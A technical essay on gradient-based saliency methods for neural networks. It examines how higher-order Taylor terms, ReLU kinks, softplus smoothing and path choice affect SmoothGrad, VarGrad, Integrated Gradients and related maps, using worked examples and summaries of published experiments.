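VarGrad cannot in general be computed by adding the variance from each order of the series, because the variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances only if the parts are uncorrelated. The noise ε is uncorrelated with ε² but not with ε³, which always has the same sign as ε. For example, f(x) = x⁴ has the noisy gradient 4x³ + 12x²ε + 12xε² + 4ε³. Adding the variances of these terms gives 144x⁴σ² + 288x²σ⁴ + 240σ⁶. The correlation between ε and ε³ adds another 288x²σ⁴. At x = 1 and σ = ½, the correct variance is 75.75, but adding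 the separate variances gives 57.75. The first-order term is absent either way.

### A cubic example

For f(x) = x³ the two series end after a few terms, so we can write them out in full. The gradient is 3x², and at a noisy copy it is

3(x + ε)² = 3x² + 6xε + 3ε²

The average of ε is 0 and the average of ε² is σ², so SmoothGrad is 3x² + 3σ². The term 6xε contributes 36x²σ² to the variance. The variance of ε² is 2σ⁴, so 3ε² contributes 18σ⁴, and VarGrad is 36x²σ² + 18σ⁴.

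Adding a linear function such as 5x to f raises every noisy gradient by 5, so the average rises by 5 and the spread stays the same. The table gives the values at x = 1 with σ = ½.

| Function | Gradient | SmoothGrad | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 3 | 3.75 | 10.125 |
| x³ + 5x | 8 | 8.75 | 10.125 |
| x³ − 3x | 0 | 0.75 | 10.125 |

Seo and colleagues concluded that VarGrad is independent of the gradient, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) repeats this when describing the method. The table shows that they are right in the sense that we can change the first derivative at the input without changing VarGrad. But VarGrad is calculated entirely from gradients at nearby points, and doubling f doubles the gradient and quadruples VarGrad.

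### When the series has no sum

The full series converges for polynomials, but it can diverge at any noise level for a softmax probability, the output that Seo and colleagues assumed, even though the average it represents is finite.

The two-class probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)) again provides an example, now with a single feature x as the logit difference. At x = 0 with σ = 2, the average gradient is about 0.15, but the running totals of the series are 0.25, 0, 0.5, −0.92 and 4.25, and the swings keep growing. As with IG, the Taylor series converges only within a distance of π from x = 0. Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, and the averages of its higher powers grow too fast for the derivatives to compensate. The first few terms are still a good approximation when σ is small, so the infinite series is best read as a guide to that case rather than as a breakdown of the map into separate contributions.

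### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Seo and colleagues also concluded from their first theorem that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. This contradicts the original description by Smilkov and colleagues, who introduced SmoothGrad as a sampling approximation to smoothing the gradient with a Gaussian kernel. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a 2024 review, still repeats the conclusion without comment.

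The cubic example makes the conclusion look plausible. SmoothGrad only lifts the curve 3x² by a constant, and the result bends just as much as before. A function with a ripple in it behaves differently:

f(u, v) = u + 0.3 sin(10v)

At v = 0 the derivatives are 1 for u and 3 for v, so the gradient map ranks v first. The ripple is only 0.3 high, however, and the derivative for v changes sign every third of a unit or so. With σ = 0.2, the SmoothGrad score of v is

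3 − 6 + 6 − 4 + 2 − … = 0.41

and u now ranks first. The 3 is the plain gradient and everything after it comes from higher derivatives. These terms add up to exactly the damping that a Gaussian average applies to a wave, a factor of e^(−2) here. "Higher-order terms reversed the ranking" and "averaging flattened the ripple" describe the same calculation, and no experiment on this function could do one without the other. The low-order terms are also a poor guide, because stopping after the first correction gives v a score of −3.

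Averaging the gradients of f over Gaussian noise gives the gradient of a smoothed function, which is f averaged over the same noise. The series of higher derivatives is one way to write this smoothed gradient. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves that SmoothGrad converges to it as the number of samples grows. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the gradients of f are bounded, there is a limit to how fast the SmoothGrad map can change as the input moves, and that more noise lowers this limit.

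Agarwal and colleagues express the SmoothGrad score without derivatives. With enough samples, the score of feature i equals the covariance between the feature's noisy value and the output, divided by σ². For x³ the covariance is 3x²σ² + 3σ⁴, so the score is again 3x² + 3σ². This is also the slope of the straight line that best fits the noisy outputs, so SmoothGrad agrees with a variant of LIME, a method that explains a model by fitting a simpler one to its outputs nearby. The map could therefore just as well be attributed to covariances as to higher derivatives.

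All of this depends on averaging signed gradients. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures of ImageNet photographs by taking absolute values, and some definitions of SmoothGrad take them before averaging. In that case, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out, the map is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model. In the ripple example, the change is enough to undo SmoothGrad's reversal:

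| Score | u | v | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | v |
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 0.41 | u |
| Average absolute gradient | 1 | 1.91 | v |
| Average squared gradient | 1 | 4.50 | v |
| VarGrad | 0 | 4.34 | v |

SmoothGrad and VarGrad both depend on higher derivatives here, but they highlight different features. SmoothGrad averages signed gradients, so the ripple's positive and negative gradients cancel, while VarGrad measures their variance.

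### SmoothTaylor

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues tried to turn the connection into a better method. In *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020), they start from a first-order expansion at some other point z, the root:

f(x) ≈ f(z) + Σᵢ (xᵢ − zᵢ) ∂f(z)/∂xᵢ

Because the choice of root z is uncertain, SmoothTaylor draws many roots and averages the contributions (xᵢ − zᵢ) ∂f(z)/∂xᵢ. IG with baseline z multiplies by the same distance, xᵢ − zᵢ, but averages the gradient along the line from z to x, whereas SmoothTaylor takes the gradient only at z. SmoothTaylor also connects IG to SmoothGrad, because if the roots are noisy copies of the input, z = x + ε, it averages gradients at noisy inputs as SmoothGrad does, but first multiplies each gradient by −εᵢ.

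Multiplying the gradient by xᵢ − zᵢ = −εᵢ makes the expected score the average of −εᵢ ∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ. For Gaussian noise, this equals −σ² times the average of the second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ² over the noisy inputs. For f(x) = x³, the expected score is −6xσ². A linear function gets an expected score of zero for every feature, however large its weights, even though the method was derived from first-order terms.

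With a finite number of roots, the gradient still affects the scores through sampling error. For a linear function with 150 roots and σ = 0.5, the typical error is about 4 per cent of the feature's derivative. Its sign is random, but its size increases with the size of the gradient. Goh and colleagues ranked image regions by average absolute score, so even this error would favour regions with large gradients.

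The SmoothTaylor experiments used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and two pretrained classifiers, DenseNet121 and ResNet152. They compared SmoothTaylor maps, made with 100 to 200 roots and noise levels of 0.3 to 0.7, with IG maps made from a black baseline and from 1 to 20 baselines of random noise. The first measure is the area under the curve of the falling class score as the map's 30 highest-ranked regions, each 15 by 15 pixels, are replaced one after another with random values. A lower area means that the map found regions the classifier relied on. The second measure is how much neighbouring pixels of the map differ, and lower is again better.

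| Method | DenseNet121: area | DenseNet121: noisiness | ResNet152: area | ResNet152: noisiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 23.63 | 1.52 | 22.87 | 1.51 |
| IG, one noise baseline | 21.51 | 1.62 | 21.05 | 1.54 |
| IG, 20 noise baselines | 21.43 | 1.39 | 21.02 | 1.32 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ = 0.3, 200 roots | 21.13 | 1.22 | 20.78 | 1.14 |

SmoothTaylor beats IG in this table, but most of the improvement in area comes from replacing the black baseline with a single noise image. On DenseNet121, that replacement lowers the area by 2.12, and SmoothTaylor lowers it by another 0.38. The maps do become clearly less noisy. Goh and colleagues also chose σ separately for each image, which brought the areas down to 19.55 and 19.30. But they chose each σ to minimise the area and then judged the map by that same area, so these figures favour the method.

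The method did poorly with both very little and very much noise. On DenseNet121, the area was 23.45 with σ = 0.0001, almost as high as for IG with a black baseline, and 23.54 with σ = 2. Goh and colleagues explain the first failure by noting that the gradient is constant within each small region of a ReLU network, and tiny noise rarely moves the input out of its region, so averaging has little effect. They again give a statistical explanation for why the method works, which is that averaging over many regions cancels the erratic part of the gradient. In the experiment they varied noise, roots and baselines, but never the Taylor terms separately.

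### What later work has made of noise averaging

Most recent work has taken the smoothing view and focused on how, and how much, to smooth. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) analyse the model as a sum of waves, where a high frequency means that the output changes quickly as a pixel's value changes. Taking a gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency, which amplifies the fast waves, while adding noise damps them. Together, these effects favour a middle band of frequencies, whose position depends on the noise level σ. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that maps made with different σ can contradict each other about the same pixel, and they propose methods for choosing σ and for combining maps across noise levels.

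They also recommend squaring the gradients before averaging, so that opposite signs cannot cancel, and argue that noise still damps fast waves. This does not hold for the ripple, whose average squared gradient is 4.5 at σ = 0.2 and stays there however much more noise we add. Noise damped the ripple in the unsquared average because positive and negative gradients cancelled, and squaring prevents that.

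Noise also produces impossible pixel values. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied SmoothGrad's usual settings to 1,000 ImageNet images and found that 12.62 per cent of the noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range. Their remedy, *AdaptGrad* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), adds less noise to pixels closer to either end of that range and none to fully black or white pixels. Each feature therefore has its own σ, so the weights of the higher derivatives in the series depend on each pixel's brightness.

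Other methods keep the average but compute it differently. Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, treat SmoothGrad's sampling as a crude estimate of an integral and replace it with expected derivatives computed through the network, which is more than 100 times faster. *DAVE* (2026) separates part of a vision transformer's computation from the raw gradient, then filters that part with Gaussian averaging.

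Averaging can also lose the feature it is supposed to reveal. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) found that adding noise to a neural weather model's input moved the highlighted areas across the map, though in their example it changed the forecast by only about 1 per cent. Because the highlights move, a pixel-by-pixel mean blurs them, so they replace it with an average that accounts for how far the highlights have moved. The type of average can matter as much as the gradients to a forecaster who wants to know which part of the atmosphere drove a prediction of rain over Paris.

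### Higher-order maps that rank features like the gradient

Both theorems describe what the maps contain. How little this may reveal about the ranking is clearest in a model where VarGrad consists entirely of higher-order terms and still ranks features as the gradient does. Suppose the output depends on the input only through one weighted sum:

f(x) = h(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)

The probability in a two-class softmax classifier with linear logits has this form. At any noisy copy of the input, the derivative for feature i is wᵢ times a number that is the same for all features. SmoothGrad is therefore wᵢ times the average of that number, and VarGrad is wᵢ² times its variance. If the average and variance are both nonzero, the gradient, SmoothGrad and VarGrad all rank the features by the size of their weights.

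Deep networks do not have this form, and the ripple shows that higher-order terms can reverse a ranking. But Seo and colleagues' theorems apply equally to both functions, so we cannot use them to tell which one a given network resembles. They show that higher derivatives "determine" the maps only in the sense that, for a smooth output and low noise, one can write both maps in terms of those derivatives. Whether the derivatives affect any highlighted feature depends on the particular network.

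## Why the Taylor account breaks down for ReLU networks

The series for IG, SmoothGrad and VarGrad assume a function with enough derivatives, which many of the image classifiers that researchers explain with these methods lack. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SmoothHess* that ResNet and VGG, two standard families, use only ReLU activations.

### Linear pieces and kinks

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions. Within a region, each ReLU is either on, passing its argument through, or off, returning zero. The other operations are weighted sums, so every logit is a linear function of the input:

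zₖ(x) = wₖ · x + cₖ

The weights wₖ and the constant cₖ change from one region to the next. Singla and colleagues use this formula and ignore the boundaries between regions, which take up no volume. At any other input, the first derivatives of a logit are the weights, and all its higher derivatives are zero. (The loss still has second derivatives, because the softmax and the logarithm are curved.)

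The Taylor series of a logit therefore stops after the first-order terms at almost every input. Yet on these logits, IG often differs from gradient × input, and SmoothGrad often differs from the gradient map. These differences arise because the gradient changes at the boundaries between linear regions, not because of higher-order terms. IG averages the gradient over the regions that the line from the baseline passes through, and SmoothGrad averages it over the regions where the noisy copies land.

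### One neuron with one kink

The simplest example is a single neuron:

f(x) = max(0, x − 1)

Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, so the output rises from 0 to 1. The function is flat around the baseline, so every Taylor term there is zero, and the series predicts an output of 0 at the input. Around the input, the function is a line with slope 1, so the series there has one term, which predicts a rise of 2.

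Gradient × input gives x a score of 2. IG uses the average slope of ½ and gives x a score of 1, which is the function's actual rise. The two methods disagree even though the function has no higher-order Taylor terms at either end of the path.

SmoothGrad behaves similarly. At x = 0.9 the gradient is 0. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy lands beyond the kink if the noise exceeds 0.1, which happens about 42 per cent of the time. SmoothGrad is therefore about 0.42 and VarGrad about 0.24 (0.42 · 0.58), while the series of higher derivatives gives 0 for both.

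A kink can also reverse a ranking. Take f(u, v) = 0.8u + max(0, v − 1), with input (2, 2) and baseline (0, 0):

| Map | u | v | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.8 | 1 | v |
| Gradient × input | 1.6 | 2 | v |
| IG | 1.6 | 1 | u |

There are no higher-order Taylor terms at the baseline or the input here, yet IG still ranks the features differently from gradient × input.

### Counting kinks instead of terms

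One way to keep the higher-order account is to represent the second derivative at each kink as a spike called a Dirac delta, as *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) does. For example, the slope of max(0, x − 1) jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1, so with this approach its second derivative has a spike there with an area of 1. Adding up the spikes along a path gives the correct change in the gradient, although the second derivative is zero everywhere else.

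The same idea gives an exact formula for the difference between IG and gradient × input. Suppose the line from the baseline crosses kinks at fractions α₁, α₂, … of its length, and the derivative for feature i jumps by Jᵢ₁, Jᵢ₂, … at these kinks. Then

IGᵢ = GIᵢ − (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (α₁Jᵢ₁ + α₂Jᵢ₂ + …)

For the single neuron, the kink lies halfway along the line and the jump is 1, so IG is 2 − 2 · ½ · 1 = 1. A kink near the input affects IG more than a kink with the same jump near the baseline, because the gradient then differs from its value at the input over more of the line.

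Curvature, in this broader sense, explains why the methods disagree, but it lies between the baseline and the input and does not affect the derivatives at either point. The formula also shows why IG equals gradient × input for a ReLU network with no bias terms and a zero baseline. Every kink then passes through zero, and a straight line from zero to a typical input crosses none of them. In the single neuron, by contrast, the bias of −1 puts the kink between the baseline and the input.

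### Replacing ReLU with softplus

The usual reply is to replace ReLU with a smooth function that closely resembles it, called softplus:

s(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

In a footnote to their 2023 paper, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that Taylor expansions don't apply to ReLU networks, and suggest using softplus networks to gain insight into ReLU networks. The sharpness β controls how closely softplus follows ReLU's kink at z = 0. The two functions differ most at that point, where softplus is (log 2)/β and ReLU is 0.

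Other papers replace ReLU in practice. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which introduced Integrated Hessians, notes that earlier Hessian-based methods find no interactions in ReLU networks. It replaces ReLU with softplus after training, before computing interactions. It also reports that approximating the interactions takes less computation when β is lower, which is a reason to smooth more than accuracy alone would justify. *H-Sets* (2026) uses a different approximation to ReLU because it gave less noisy explanations.

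Lundstrom and Razaviyayn provide the strongest support for this reply. They prove that IG scores for softplus versions of a network approach the IG scores of the original as β goes to infinity, under these conditions:

- **The network:** it has finitely many nodes and takes inputs from a bounded box. Each layer applies an analytic function and then, for each of its outputs, either ReLU or nothing. This covers max functions too, because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.
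- **The replacement:** softplus with the same β takes the place of every ReLU, including those inside max functions.
- **The line:** except for a portion of zero length, the line from the baseline to the input stays within a set of well-behaved points. Around each of these points the network equals an analytic function, and the gradient of the softplus version approaches the network's own gradient. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that such a set exists and fills the box except for a part with no volume.

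The last condition can fail even though the excluded points have no volume, because the whole line may run along a kink. Their example is max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The two features are equal everywhere on the line, so the partial derivatives don't exist there and IG is undefined. Max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values, can create such ties when a patch of an image has a uniform colour.

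Softplus doesn't settle the scores in this case, because their limit as β → ∞ depends on how we write the network. If we write the function as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, the softplus version gives each feature ½ for every β. Applying ReLU a second time, as in ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) + x₂, leaves the function unchanged, but the slope of the softplus version with respect to x₁ is now ½ · ⅔ along the line, so the scores are ⅓ for x₁ and ⅔ for x₂.

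### How far the softplus series reaches

The limit theorem concerns the IG integral, but the scores of a softplus network can still be split into Taylor terms only if the Taylor series converges along the line from the baseline to the input.

With softplus in place of ReLU, the single neuron becomes s(x − 1). IG gives x a score of s(1) − s(−1), which is exactly 1 for every β. The Taylor series is less reliable. A series converges only as far as the nearest point where the function breaks down, and this includes points with complex values. Softplus breaks down where 1 + exp(βz) is zero, and the nearest such points are z = ±iπ/β, where i is the square root of −1. In terms of x, they lie at 1 ± iπ/β, so the series at the baseline reaches a distance of

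√(1 + π²/β²)

The input is 2 away from the expansion point, so the series converges there only if β is below π/√3, or about 1.8. At that sharpness, softplus approximates ReLU poorly. It outputs 0.38 at the kink, where ReLU outputs 0, and the total change in output to be explained is only 1.

The table shows what happens when we add up the terms of the baseline series, evaluated at the input, up to a given order.

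| Function | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 5 | Order 10 | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 23.42 | 1 |
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With β = 1, the series converges quickly to the correct total. With β = 10, which approximates ReLU much more closely, the first few terms are almost zero and the later ones grow without limit. Expanding at the input doesn't help, since the input is just as far from the kink.

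As β increases, the series' radius of convergence shrinks towards the distance from the baseline to the kink. So when softplus closely approximates ReLU, the series converges only up to about the kink, before the slope has changed, and diverges beyond it. Lowering β increases the radius but makes softplus a worse approximation of ReLU. This counts against the usual reply, because a softplus network can't be arbitrarily close to the original and still have a series that converges past the kink.

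### Smoothing changes the answer

Torop and colleagues tested how β affects the interactions found in a softplus network. They trained a six-layer ReLU network to memorise the function Kx₁x₂, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants of the plane, and measured the interaction between the features at the centre, where the quadrants meet. The four values of K average 2.5, but as β varied from 0.1 to 10,000, the softplus Hessian matched this average only over a narrow range of β. They attribute this to softplus smoothing every neuron inside the network, which weights the points around the input unevenly.

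The paper's own method, SmoothHess, instead averages the network's output over Gaussian noise around the input and takes the Hessian of this smoothed function. Its estimate stayed close to 2.5 except at very low noise, where it picked up small irregularities in the trained network.

Averaging the Hessians at the noisy copies gives zero, because the copies almost never land exactly on a kink. The second derivative is nonzero if we average the function first. For max(0, x − 1) at x = 0.9 with σ = 0.5, it is about 0.78. SmoothHess estimates the smoothed function's Hessian from gradients alone, by multiplying each noisy gradient by its noise, averaging, and dividing by σ². The same correction applies to SmoothTaylor's expected scores for ReLU logits, which depend on the smoothed function's second derivatives because the network's own second derivatives average to zero.

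SmoothGrad gives the first-order term of the smoothed function's Taylor expansion at the input, and the SmoothHess matrix gives the second-order term. This expansion is valid for ReLU networks, but it describes the smoothed function rather than the network we set out to explain.

The smoothed function's derivatives can still help approximate the original network. Torop and colleagues used local approximations to predict a ResNet-18's logits at random points within a distance of 0.25 of images from CIFAR10, a set of small photographs. The mean squared error was 0.30 for the plain gradient, 0.013 for SmoothGrad, and 0.00098 for SmoothGrad with the smoothed Hessian added. The network is clearly nonlinear over this distance, although its own Hessian is zero at almost every point. The test measured how well each approximation predicted outputs, not whether the added terms would change which pixels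 rank highest.

### Smooth activations in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, mostly use smooth activations, so ReLU's kinks are less of a problem there. BERT, GPT-2 and the original Vision Transformer use GELU, which multiplies its argument by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. The Llama models and many others use SwiGLU, which is built from Swish. *Comprehensive Survey of Complex-Valued Neural Networks* (2024) gives the formula for Swish as the argument multiplied by its sigmoid:

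Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Swish has derivatives of every order, but its series at zero converges only for z between −π and π, for the same reason as the softplus series. GELU's series converges everywhere, but stopping it early can give a meaningless result. At z = 6, for example, the output is almost exactly 6, but the series reaches this value by cancelling terms as large as 2.5 million.

A smooth activation function doesn't guarantee a usable Taylor series for the whole network, because other parts of a transformer also limit convergence. Attention and normalisation layers divide by quantities that can be zero at complex inputs, even if they are always positive at real ones. Many large language models also send each token to only a few of their subnetworks, and their output can jump where this choice changes.

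### Measuring interactions without derivatives

Nonlinearity and interaction can also be defined by comparing outputs at points a finite distance apart. For a single feature, we can compare the output at the midpoint with the outputs at the two ends:

f(0) − 2f(1) + f(2)

This is zero for any linear function. For max(0, x − 1) it is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1, so it detects the kink that the derivatives at both ends miss.

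For interactions, the Harsanyi dividend does the same job, and the earlier formula for two features extends to any set S. Let f(x_T) be the output when the features in T have their input values and all others are at the baseline. The dividend of S is

H(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) f(x_T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of features in each set. The sum subtracts whatever smaller groups of features can achieve by themselves. For a single feature, H is simply the change in output when we switch that feature on. The dividends of all nonempty sets add up to f(x) − f(b), whether or not the function is smooth.

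For f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and both together raise it to 1. The dividend of the pair is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the whole output is an interaction. Yet the Taylor interaction terms are all zero at both the baseline and the input. The dividend is still well defined, but Deng and colleagues' theorem that these terms add up to it doesn't hold here, because their proof assumes that the infinite Taylor series equals the function.

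Dividends depend on the baseline, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional feature, so 20 features require about a million outputs. Dividends also don't capture how the model behaves between "off" and "on". With a baseline of 0, a neuron max(0, x − 1) and a straight line x/2 have the same dividend at an input of 2, although only the neuron is nonlinear.

This last limit matters for IG. The table compares two neurons at (1, 1) with a zero baseline. Each outputs 1 when both features are on and 0 when either is off.

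| Function | Dividend of the pair | Shapley values | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 2) | 1 | ½, ½ | ⅔, ⅓ |

The Shapley values are the same in both rows, but IG gives the features equal scores for one neuron and ranks x₁ first for the other, because it also uses the gradients along the line from the baseline to the input. Dividends can therefore replace Taylor interaction terms when explaining the Shapley value, but explaining IG also requires knowing how the function behaves between the baseline and the input.

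## What an experiment must hold fixed to isolate the terms

A researcher who replaces a gradient map with IG or SmoothGrad changes several things at once, and any of them can change which features rank highest:

- Multiplication by the input, which is part of IG but not of the gradient map or SmoothGrad.
- The baseline, which only IG needs.
- The points where the method takes gradients: the input alone, a line or a cloud.
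- The output explained, which differed between the original papers on the gradient map and IG.
- Absolute values and clipping in the display. A feature with a score of −6 ranks below one with a score of 5 until someone takes absolute values. Clipping the top 1 per cent of scores makes about 500 pixels of a 224 by 224 image look equally important.

### A two-by-two comparison

Two of these properties are enough to mislead. Take the function

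f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₁x₂²

at the input (1, 2) with a baseline of zero. We can use either the gradient at the input or the average gradient along the line, and we can either multiply it by the input or not. The table gives the scores of x₁ and x₂ for all four combinations.

| | Without multiplication | With multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 7, 4 | 7, 8 |
| Average gradient along the line | 4.33, 1.33 | 4.33, 2.67 |

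The top row contains the gradient map and gradient × input. Multiplying by the input is enough to reverse the ranking of x₁ and x₂, because x₂ is twice as far from the baseline as x₁. In the right-hand column, averaging the gradients reverses the ranking again, because IG gives the third-order term x₁x₂² a third of the weight that gradient × input gives it.

The gradient map and IG both rank x₁ first because multiplying by the input reverses the ranking and the higher-order term reverses it back. Someone who compared only these two maps could wrongly conclude that the higher-order term made no difference. A fair comparison keeps the multiplication the same on both sides by comparing IG with gradient × input.

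Even then, we can't change how much each Taylor order counts while keeping the averaging fixed, because for these two methods changing one means changing the other. But we can make the change gradually by weighting the gradient at each fraction α of the line by αᵖ. A Taylor term of order K then counts in proportion to 1/(p + K). Setting p to 0 gives IG, and as p grows, the ranking approaches that of gradient × input. In the example, the top-ranked feature switches from x₁ to x₂ as p rises past 5.

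An experiment that varies the baseline can also change the weights of the Taylor orders. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages IG over many baselines spread along the original line and proves that the result equals a single weighted average of the gradients on that line. Spreading the baselines evenly, for example, is the same as setting p to 1.

### Changing only the path

A cleaner test keeps the network, the output, the baseline and the input fixed and changes only the route between the two endpoints. The score of feature i on any path is the integral of its derivative over the feature's own movement:

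Aᵢ = ∫ (∂f/∂xᵢ) dxᵢ

If f has no interactions, it is a sum of functions of one feature each, so the derivative for feature i depends only on xᵢ. Integrating it along a path gives the change in that feature's function, regardless of how the other features change. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) calls attribution for such functions completely path independent. Any difference between two paths' attributions must therefore come from how they divide interactions among the features.

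For the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the scores depend on the path taken from (0, 0). Let x₁ = t and x₂ = tᵖ, with t rising from 0 to 1. The scores are then 1/(p + 1) for x₁ and p/(p + 1) for x₂. The straight line, with p = 1, gives each feature ½. With p = 3, x₂ lags behind x₁ and the scores are ¼ and ¾. The function x₁³ + 5x₂² also has second- and third-order terms, but its scores are 1 and 5 on every one of these paths.

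With two features, the difference between a feature's attributions along two paths equals the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ integrated over the area between the paths. For x₁x₂, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the difference equals the area. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) derives the corresponding formula for any number of features and any smooth change of path, and again the only derivatives of f that matter are mixed ones.

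The test also works for ReLU networks, where higher-order Taylor terms are zero or undefined. For the neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), integrating the gradient along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) attributes ½ to each feature, while raising x₁ first and then x₂ attributes 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂.

This test has two limits, however. Two paths can agree even when there are interactions, because areas on opposite sides can cancel. Independent terms also score the same on every path, so the test cannot show whether they affect a map. It changes only what Deng and colleagues call the allocation weights of the interactions, not the terms themselves.

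Many published comparisons of "path methods" do not meet these conditions. *FRInGe* (2026) notes that the methods it compares differ in their reference points, paths and gradient averaging. One of them, Manifold IG, constructs its path with a generative model, and the path runs between the model's reconstructions of the baseline and input rather than the originals.

### Guided IG

Guided IG keeps the endpoints fixed. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues designed it to avoid stretches of the straight line where irrelevant pixels have large gradients (*Guided Integrated Gradients*, 2021). At each step, it finds the 10 per cent of unfinished pixels with the smallest absolute gradients and moves only those towards their final values, so pixels with large gradients tend to move later.

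They measured how well each map separated the pixels that people had marked as the object from the rest. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Because this measure depends only on the ranking of pixels, a difference in score means that the rankings differ. They also repeated the comparison with other baselines, which makes it a two-way design:

| Network and images | Map | Black baseline | Black and white, averaged | Two random baselines, averaged |
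|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, ImageNet | IG | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| Inception, ImageNet | Guided IG | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.722 |
| ResNet, Open Images | IG | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
| ResNet, Open Images | Guided IG | 0.630 | 0.625 | 0.607 |

With a black baseline, changing the path raised the score by 0.057 on ImageNet and 0.073 on Open Images, another photo dataset. With random baselines, the gain on Open Images shrank to 0.007. So the path affects the ranking, but how much it affects the score depends on the baseline.

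The direction of the effect also varies. For a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, the guided path lowered the score from 0.833 to 0.619 on 165 images. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised the score to 0.863. On ImageNet, the same constraint lowered Guided IG's score from 0.712 to 0.696, closer to IG's.

Another experiment by Kapishnikov and colleagues measures interactions more directly than they intended. They followed random closed loops from an image through two other points and back, adding up each pixel's scores. They argued that each pixel's total should be zero and treated any other result as error. Over 50 loops for each of 200 images, IG's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times Guided IG's, depending on the network.

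Without interactions, every pixel's total would be zero for both methods. For the function x₁x₂, going from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) and straight back gives totals of −½ for x₁ and ½ for x₂. IG's totals are therefore a sign of interactions between pixels in all three networks, apart from errors in calculating the integrals. Guided IG's smaller totals show that its scores depend less on the loop, but not that it divides the interactions correctly between a baseline and an image.

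### Spectral IG

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) choose the path from the image alone. They use singular value decomposition to split the difference between image and baseline into simple layers. They then add the layers along the path, from the strongest, which usually hold broad shapes, to the weakest, which hold fine texture and noise.

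Their comparison includes nine other methods, but only part of it tests the effect of the path alone. IG, Guided IG and Spectral IG all start from a black image and take 200 steps. Three of the other methods start from a blurred image, an adversarial example or a random reference, so they change the baseline as well as the path.

The main measure, DiffID, adds pixels in order of their scores and tracks the network's confidence, then does the same while removing them. It is the difference between the areas under the two curves, and higher is better. On ImageNet, the results for the three comparable methods were:

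| Path from black image to input | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
| Smallest gradients first (Guided IG) | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Strongest layers first (Spectral IG) | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

DiffID also depends only on ranking, so the three paths rank pixels differently in every network. This is good evidence that how interactions are shared affects which pixels a map highlights. The effect on quality was smaller elsewhere, such as with VGG16 on photographs of flowers, where IG scored 0.318 and Spectral IG scored 0.322.

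The overlap setting moves the path from strict ordering towards the straight line, which it reaches at 1. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, DiffID stayed at 0.342 for overlaps of 0.4 and 0.5, then fell to 0.230 at 0.6. Kim and colleagues suggest that the path had become too similar to IG's. A more specific possible cause is that, under their formula, the strongest layer is complete before the weakest layers begin only for overlaps up to 0.5. Above that, they come in partly together.

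The ordering did not help for text. On DistilBERT, a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, IG scored 0.272. Spectral IG scored 0.214 with an overlap of 0.1 and 0.271 with an overlap of 0.9. The choice of path again affected the score, but this time IG's straight line did better.

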